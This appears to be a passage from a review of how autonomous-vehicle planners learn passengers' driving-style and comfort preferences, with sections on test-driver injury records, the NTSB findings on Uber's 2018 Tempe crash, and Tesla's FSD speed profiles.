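Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, found that tuning more than three parameters of their planner from a passenger's comparisons took an impractical number of drives. There was a second problem, which is that a passenger has to sit through the bad settings as well as the good ones. Their solution is to let a "virtual decision-maker" answer some questions before the passenger gets in:

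1. They build a statistical model of how human drivers took the same route.
2. They simulate the planner with settings from across the whole range and score each by how well it fits that model.
3. They give the learning software the pairs with the largest differences in score, marked as less reliable than a real passenger's answers.

In a simulation experiment, this method found a good driving style faster and tried fewer unsuitable ones. The virtual answers come from drivers, so it matters that the passenger can overrule them. A passenger who wants an unusually gentle ride would need more comparisons to get it.

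*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) takes a similar approach, first tuning a planner's weights on a numerical objective and then asking for comparisons. Both versions tested clearly outperformed comparisons alone. The most practical use of passengers' time seems to be asking them only to refine a reasonable initial guess.

### Learning from corrections

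Drivers who use cruise control already give feedback whenever they press a pedal. Schwager and colleagues used it to adjust a system that controls only the car's speed, slowing for bends and lower speed limits. When a driver corrects the speed somewhere, the software updates its plan for that stretch of road:

1. It extends the correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds of driving, because people react late.
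2. It averages the corrected speed with its own planned speed, because people overreact.
3. It smooths the result.

If the car takes a bend at 50 km/h and the driver speeds up to 60 km/h, the car will take the bend at 55 km/h next time. If the driver again speeds up to 60 km/h, the car will then take it at 57.5 km/h.

In a driving simulator, 43 people used both the original system and the adaptive one, which significantly increased satisfaction and reduced interventions. This is better evidence than a measure of how closely a model copies someone, because the people the system learned from also judged the result. But the participants were all drivers who regularly used driver assistance, and they had pedals, which a robotaxi passenger would not have. The method leaves the speed unchanged wherever the person does nothing, so it would not slow down for the many passengers who would silently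 put up with a bend taken too fast.

The software learns separately for each place because an earlier study with the same speed control found that drivers intervened consistently at a few bends on their commute but not at similar ones. A single weight on sideways acceleration could not represent this difference.

Corrections can also teach a car to break rules. The base system sets its speed to the legal limit, but drivers can add an offset, such as 5 km/h, which the software copies directly. A driver who regularly adds an offset could train the car to speed.

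In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used corrections on a larger scale. They sorted moments when drivers took over into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which helped them find situations where driving style matters, such as coming up behind a cyclist. They then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. They trained a planner further on most of these clips and rewarded it for staying close to what the human driver did, so despite the paper's title, they used human feedback mainly to choose which drivers to imitate.

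Five professional annotators compared the tuned planner with the original in 199 scenes. They judged the tuned one as good or better about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a version trained by ordinary imitation. Li and colleagues had picked scenes in which the original planner was far from the desired style. More importantly, the annotators judged which trajectory better matched an aggressive style. They did not ride in the car, and nobody asked them which trajectory they would prefer as passengers.

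### Three invented passengers

Mo and colleagues' *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes software that learns how much weight to give speed, acceleration and motion sickness. The software compares a passenger's average emotion scores for simulated motorway drives of up to a minute, and treats the drive with the higher average as the one the passenger preferred.

In a real car, an occupant-monitoring system would have to measure these emotions, and facial recognition has done badly at detecting when passengers feel unsafe. Mo and colleagues avoided the problem by generating the scores from formulas for three invented passengers:

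- Alice's score is simply the car's speed.
- Bob's score is the speed minus penalties for acceleration and sickness.
- Zoey's score rises with speed until her predicted sickness reaches 1 out of 10 on the Misery Scale, and then drops by more than 1,000 points.

They tested each passenger at three levels of susceptibility to sickness. The table gives the average emotion score over four test drives, first with equal weights and then with the learned ones. The scales differ between passengers.

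| Passenger | Low susceptibility | Medium susceptibility | High susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 17.34 → 18.82 | 19.82 → 20.07 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
| Bob | 15.43 → 15.49 | 15.85 → 15.10 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
| Zoey | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

Scores improved in seven of the nine cases, though some of the gains are fragile. For Alice at low and medium susceptibility, only one of the four drives improved, but by enough to raise the average. At high susceptibility, her average predicted sickness roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.14, but the case still counts as a success because her formula ignores sickness.

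Zoey's large drop came from one drive in which her sickness reached 1.08 and stayed above 1 for nearly eight seconds. A weighted sum can make crossing a threshold less likely, but it always allows the crossing if the car gains enough speed in return. A hard constraint on predicted sickness would serve someone like Zoey better.

Mo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one attribute missing, which directly tests an incomplete objective. The incomplete versions did surprisingly well. The versions without sickness and without acceleration each had the highest score in four of the nine cases, while the full version was best in only one. Acceleration causes sickness, so each attribute can partly stand in for the other. However, the ride was rougher without the acceleration term (0.72 m/s² on average, compared with 0.56). Without the sickness term, Zoey crossed her threshold in two of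 12 test drives instead of one, a difference too small to mean much.

The overlap also makes the weights hard to interpret. Bob's formula penalises sickness at every level of susceptibility, but when he was highly susceptible, the learned weight on sickness was only 0.03, while the weight on acceleration was 0.42. An engineer who took these weights as Bob's preferences would wrongly conclude that he hardly minds feeling sick.

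The passengers were invented, so the experiment can show only that the method learns from scores that follow a fixed rule. Each case used 256 learning drives, or more than four hours of driving, and assumed that the passenger's preferences did not change.

### Spoken requests

Talking to the car is much quicker than making comparisons. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports a test of spoken instructions in a real vehicle, using an AI model that handles both images and text. Participants gave at least five instructions in each scenario. For each instruction, they took one trip with the car's default controller and one with a controller that the model adjusted, without knowing which was which. The study measured how often someone took over from the car.

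| Instruction | Default controller | Adjusted controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 19.44% | 5.56% |
| Indirect | 36.11% | 8.33% |

This is some of the best evidence for personalisation, because people experienced the motion and could act on what they felt. The numbers may be small, though, as the percentages match 7, 2, 13 and 3 takeovers out of 36. The default controller also kept its usual settings whatever people asked for, so the test shows that responding to passengers is better than ignoring them. A simple switch for a faster or slower ride might have prevented many of the same takeovers, at least when people gave direct instructions.

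Using language to learn preferences introduces its own errors. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passenger instructions measurably changed a planner's trajectories, but that the change depended on how clear the instructions were and how well they related to the scene.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines spoken requests with long-term habits. Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving. A model trained on this data learned to predict a person's driving style from the questionnaire alone. Ten evaluators then rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the model's driving resembled the driver's own. Average ratings for four drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an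 earlier method. Two of the four were people whose driving the model had not trained on.

That is impressive imitation, but it leaves open whether these people would want to be passengers in a car that drives as they do.

### Inferring what passengers do not say

In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) study unstated preferences directly, using descriptions of realistic trips collected from 226 adults through questionnaires and interviews. Each record includes what the passenger might say, along with their age, mood, physical condition, posture, trust in automated cars and circumstances.

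A language model reads the record and infers the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, travel preference and risk tolerance. From these it produces an objective for the planner, made up of a destination and a driving style (aggressive, standard or conservative). In one example, a mother holding her one-month-old baby urgently needs to get to hospital. She asks for a gentle ride, and the model chooses the conservative style despite the urgency.

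On 240 real test cases, the model chose the right style 85% of the time and the right destination 81% of the time, up from 61% and 38% before training on this data. Average accuracy across the two was 83% with the full record and 51% with only the passenger's words. This supports the idea that passengers leave out much of what a planner needs to know.

Most of that improvement came from the written description of the situation, which raised accuracy from 59% to 83% when Luo and colleagues added it last. But these descriptions can give away the answer. One describes a passenger as "experiencing severe motion sickness", which a real car would have to work out from cameras and microphones. The reported accuracy is therefore probably much higher than a car could achieve.

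Three styles also describe what people want only coarsely. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that two passengers who both want "aggressive" driving may disagree about following distance or overtaking. They tested the planner in nuPlan by pairing nuPlan's traffic scenes with passenger records, and the different objectives produced different trajectories. They have not tested it with passengers or in a real vehicle.

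### Why safety stays out of personalisation

Most of these systems try to keep passengers' preferences from changing the parts of the objective that prevent crashes. Theiner and colleagues put safety in hard constraints and let the passenger's answers change only the cost function. Luo and colleagues keep the planner's existing safety constraints whatever driving style the passenger seems to want.

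There are good reasons to learn comfort weights, but not collision-avoidance weights, from passengers. Passengers can tell whether a gap felt too small, but they can't judge crash risk from a safe arrival, since a ride that narrowly avoided a crash also ends safely. The risk also falls on cyclists and other drivers, who have no say in the passenger's settings. A system that learns by trying different weights will try some bad ones, and these are dangerous when they affect collision avoidance rather than just unpleasant, as they are for braking comfort.

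*Drive My Way* is an exception. Its reward combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and the passenger's request changes all three weights. It also changes the time to collision below which the car loses its safety reward, with a looser threshold for aggressive driving. A language model proposes these values within preset bounds, and experts review them. The results on Bench2Drive were as follows:

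| Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Average speed | Average gap ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |

Aggressive and conservative driving differ in success by about nine of the benchmark's 220 routes, which could be chance. The difference did not appear in a version with fixed weights, where success was about 71% for every style even though the threshold still varied. So if the loss is real, the lower priority on safety relative to efficiency is a more likely cause than the threshold. Asking for aggressive driving in emergency-braking scenarios cut the driving score from 95 to 84 for one driver's profile, but by only one or two points for the other three.

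Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk, but this gives less protection than it seems to because the weight on speed can still rise. The three preference weights always add up to 1, so when learning raised Alice's weight on speed from 0.33 to 0.97, speed counted almost three times as much relative to collision risk. In the test drives with these learned weights and high susceptibility to sickness, her lowest time to collision averaged 1.55 seconds, the shortest of the nine cases, and the safety supervisor intervened most often, in 4.3% of frames.

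The supervisor is the main component that keeps preferences separate from safety. It checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and replaces the command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. It intervened in 1.621% of learning frames, or about four quarter-second frames per minute, but the ride could be rough. The simulated car exceeded its motion limits 106 times, 16 of them during the supervisor's interventions and the rest when the planner had failed to find a solution. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s².

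Safety and style probably can't be separated completely, since following distance affects both. A reasonable division would be to set a minimum gap that no passenger can change and use passenger preferences to choose among longer gaps.

### More than one passenger

Mo and colleagues assume that the car carries one person. With two people, the planner needs a rule for combining their preferences, and the obvious rule is to average them.

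Suppose one rider's weight on squared acceleration is 0.05 and the other's is 0.22. Riding alone, the first would get stops at about 3.2 m/s² and the second at 1.5 m/s². Averaging the weights gives 0.135 and a braking rate of 1.9 m/s², whereas averaging the braking rates gives 2.3 m/s². Averaging the weights minimises the riders' total disutility only if a second of delay matters equally to both, and their choices between rides cannot show whether it does.

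The drivers' preferences in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* fell into two groups, and a car tuned to the average of the two might please neither. Li and colleagues averaged their five annotators' scores to reduce individual bias. This makes sense for judging whether driving matches a label, but it would hide real disagreement about what makes a good ride.

For motion sickness, it seems better to plan for the most susceptible person on board. In the stopping example, braking at 1.5 m/s² instead of 3.2 delays the other rider by less than three seconds per stop, which is minor if it keeps their companion from being sick. The choice is harder for driving style, because a gap that reassures one rider can seem like a needless delay to another.

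## Injury records and rider reports from vehicles on the road

Most participants in experiments so far have ridden in simulators, on test tracks or with a human driver standing in for the automated system. Robotaxi companies now carry paying passengers every day, which should produce better evidence, but they publish little about how those rides feel. Some of the most specific information comes from workplace injury records, because the companies employ people to ride in cars during tests.

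### Injuries to test drivers

In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reviewed records that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The records show at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) reports 16 at Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain, mostly from abrupt braking or rapid steering.

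According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. In at least two other cases the car braked hard without a clear cause, possibly because its software perceived an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox's drivers described repeated hard stops, some for nonexistent road debris and some because an internal fault had shut down the whole automated system.

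Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet has driven.

Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, drove more test miles, so the rise does not show that the cars got rougher. For example, if Waymo's test drivers covered 20 million miles in the two years, 16 injuries would be one per 1.25 million miles. But the injury records do not include mileage, and Waymo's figure of "tens of millions" of miles may cover a different period.

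Zoox is also right that some hard stops are justified. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a Waymo that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. That stop may have prevented something much worse. To judge the stop, we would need to know when the children became visible and whether the car could have slowed down earlier.

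The injuries are weak evidence that the planners' objectives leave out comfort. If the perception software wrongly detects a person ten metres ahead, the fault is in that software, because braking as hard as possible is the right response under almost any sensible objective, even one with a large weight on comfort. A comfort term also cannot soften a stop that happens because the planner has shut down.

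The records are also a poor guide to passengers' experience. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the cars, which are often modified models such as Toyota Highlanders running software that isn't ready for driverless use. Some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots. A fast-turning steering wheel caught another test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack, which cannot happen to someone in the back seat. But test drivers watch the road and may be able to brace themselves, unlike a passenger who is reading. SlashGear points out that Zoox reports only employees' injuries to OSHA, so a rider hurt in the same kind of stop would not appear in the records.

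Unnecessary braking also endangers people outside the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Zoox in May 2024 after its vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcycles hit them from behind. Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 and says it fixed the defect, but its test drivers said its Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. A company therefore has a safety reason to prevent unnecessary braking even if its vehicles' objective doesn't account for the passenger.

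### How Uber's test car delayed hard braking

Making a car wait before it brakes can prevent unnecessary hard stops. Uber built such a delay into its test cars, and the delay was in effect when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

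In normal driving, Uber's software kept changes in speed and direction gradual. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then followed these steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the human operator. In that time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
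2. If the hazard remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The software detected Herzberg early but did not work out where she was going:

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
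| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Detected her by radar, but classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", losing its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Classified her as a static unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Predicted that a bicycle would be in its path, could no longer steer around it, and began the one-second delay |
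| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Ended the delay, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The car was slowing a little throughout the delay because its route included a right turn ahead.

It is easy to put too much blame on the delay itself. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and its rules would have ruled out hard braking even without it, because the collision was already unavoidable within the limits. Suppose Uber had removed both the delay and the rule against braking to soften an impact. If braking had then built up at 5 m/s³ to the maximum of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 31 mph instead of 39. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. (These estimates start from the slowing already under way and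 assume that the brakes respond immediately.)

The jerk limit therefore mattered about as much as the other two rules together. At 5 m/s³, it was close to nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³, although the braking limit of 7 m/s² was far above any of the comfort limits from experiments. This is a real case of a planner that could not brake hard enough in an emergency, though it does not prove that Uber chose the jerk limit for comfort.

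Better perception would have let the car stop both smoothly and safely. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. A car at 45 mph covers at least 80 metres in that time, and stopping within 80 metres takes braking of about 2.5 m/s². A planner bound by nuPlan's comfort limits could have made that stop.

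The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable for a system under development, since such systems make errors. It objected that Uber combined this delay with a design that would not brake solely to make a crash less severe, and relied on one person to catch whatever the software missed. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

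Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

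After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, kept Volvo's system on, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This is some evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, but by then Uber was testing newer software at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### Whether Uber delayed braking to make the ride smoother

In the Tempe case, Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), gave the aim as reducing "erratic vehicle behavior". A later NTSB presentation, Poland (2022), again attributes the delay to possible false positives. Commentators have sometimes described the case more broadly, as a company choosing comfort over safety.

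The comfort explanation first came from outside Uber. Streetsblog California quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who argued that more cautious software is safer but less comfortable because it brakes unnecessarily more often. His account is plausible, but it is not evidence of what Uber's engineers intended.

A 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, reported that Uber's product team asked engineers in the November before the crash to develop measures of rider experience. The team set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Leaders of the self-driving unit also wanted to impress the new chief executive with a pleasant ride. Two days after the product team's request, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

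In the email, the engineers gave a safety reason, writing that emergency actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that restricting the car to gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests that one document may have led to the other, but another employee said that teams in the unit often did not know what the others were doing, which makes the link less certain.

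The evidence best supports false alarms as the main reason for the delay, and pressure for a smoother ride may have made the delay more attractive. The two reasons are hard to separate completely because braking for a shadow is both dangerous in traffic and unpleasant for the passenger.

In Uber's measure of rider experience, a "bad experience" was one in which a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or might have startled passengers (CityLab, 2018). Counting these incidents is a sensible proxy for comfort, but the count falls when the software ignores hazards as well as when it recognises them better. Suppose a car makes 100 hard stops in a month, 99 for shadows and one for a pedestrian. Fixing the false alarms would reduce the count to one, but suppressing every hard stop would reduce it to zero, a slightly better score for a car that no longer brakes hard for the pedestrian.

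Uber had noticed that passengers dislike sudden braking, a preference planners often neglect, and was measuring it. But the measure did not distinguish necessary stops from unnecessary ones, so it could still reward worse driving. This problem differs from the usual concern about incomplete objectives, which is that they omit such preferences.

### What is known about ordinary riders

Uber's internal figures are unusual because they measure unpleasant moments rather than crashes. In one week of March 2017, its cars on a loop in Tempe averaged two miles between bad experiences. In BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Walker Smith, an outside expert, said this rate probably compares poorly with human driving, if the incidents really felt bad to someone in the car. He also cautioned against drawing conclusions from one week of data on how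 often operators intervened. The cars were early test vehicles, so the figure is weak evidence about robotaxis today.

Published rider accounts are more recent but less systematic. The sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes that Hively described earlier are memorable, and people are more likely to write about them than about a slightly jerky trip. Mild nausea may go unreported for the same reason, although Business Insider mentions a BuzzFeed reporter who got carsick during an Uber demonstration.

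In the crash reports reviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always overcautious ones, which suggests that riders are likely to meet this kind of mistake. One car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A stop like that could frighten a passenger even if the car braked gently, and a planner that simply put more weight on caution might make such stops more common. Still, crashes are rare and unrepresentative, so they cannot show how often Waymo's cars are too cautious on ordinary trips.

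Some riders are relaxed enough to fall asleep. Bloomberg's *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that companies do not publish statistics on sleeping customers or emergencies during rides. Officials in Austin said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

Sleep is weak evidence of comfort, even though Makris counts being able to sleep as part of it. People also fall asleep because they are drunk, ill or at the end of a night shift, and many of them would have slept in any vehicle. City officials hear only about incidents in which someone could not be woken easily or somebody called for help. These reports leave out passengers who dozed comfortably and woke up on arrival, and those who were too nervous to close their eyes. The number of reported incidents is also small for a service of this size. Waymo was already providing over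 50,000 trips a week across its cities in May 2024, or about 2.6 million a year.

Comparing similar trips would give better evidence. For instance, if passengers on evening rides slept more often after a software update made braking gentler, the update would be a likely reason. Companies could make this comparison from their own records.

### Why crash rates do not measure the ride

Waymo's safety record is much better documented than its riders' comfort. By the company's own comparison, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that an independent study by an American insurance industry institute also found a lower crash rate.

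The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that about 185 occurred. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a report that gives the distance driven as 271 million miles. The rate is therefore about one injury-causing crash per 1.5 million miles, or one in roughly 290,000 five-mile rides. Someone who took two of these rides a day would go about 400 years, on average, between injury-causing crashes.

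The car could lurch on every one of those rides without changing the crash rate, because a hard stop without a collision is not a crash. The IIHS researchers had to remove reports in which no real crash had taken place. This makes sense for comparing safety, but it discards events that would be useful for studying comfort.

Cars with equally low crash rates can give very different rides, because a car can avoid crashes by slowing down early or by stopping sharply whenever a situation is uncertain. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars protect people from injury in crashes. If Waymo omits a comfort term, the omission has not prevented this. The record provides almost no evidence about passengers' nausea, fear or impatience.

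### What companies disclose and let people choose

Tesla gives the clearest public account of a driving-style setting. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system drives the car while a human watches the road and remains responsible. The Model S manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
| --- | --- |
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit |
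| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The car combines the profile with the posted limit, navigation data, the speed of surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas. It saves the driver's choice for the next trip.

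These profiles cover only part of what passengers care about. The descriptions mention speed, lane choice and lane changes, but not whether Sloth brakes more gently than Mad Max or leaves a longer gap to the car in front. In driving-style experiments, a calm style usually combined several of these features. A Tesla owner cannot tell from the descriptions whether Sloth will help a passenger who gets carsick.

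The profiles also combine several settings, so a driver who wants to go fast but stay in one lane has no obvious choice. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World columnist who uses the system complains that the control for choosing a maximum speed now selects a profile instead. A reviewer for the enthusiast site Teslarati found large gaps between neighbouring profiles in one software version, and abrupt braking when switching from Mad Max to Hurry. These are only two people's impressions.

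Driving-style settings can affect more than comfort. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that an earlier version had profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and that the last two allowed the car to roll through stops illegally. A setting presented as a matter of taste therefore changed how the car behaved around other people at junctions. The article also says the profiles were hard to tell apart in normal driving, so they may have affected legal compliance more than the passenger's experience.

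The person choosing a Tesla profile is also the supervising driver, who can brake or take the wheel at any moment, and so may accept a faster style than a robotaxi passenger would. The fact that Sloth is the default does not show that most people prefer it, because Tesla might have chosen it for caution. How many drivers change the setting cannot be determined from car sales.

Companies say more about safety than about ride comfort. Waymo publishes its crash comparison along with the mileage for each city. A Zoox vice president told Axios, according to SlashGear, that the company adds up the total safety risk from hardware, software and operations. Neither disclosure shows how a planner ranks a gentle trajectory against a faster one, or whether the planner accounts for motion sickness.

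Companies mostly do not publish the objectives used in their production vehicles. Tesla's manual describes how its profiles are meant to behave, but not the attributes or weights behind that behaviour. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a rough stop came from a missing comfort term, a low weight on comfort, a false alarm or a real emergency. Uber's limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ are public because federal investigators examined its system after it killed someone.
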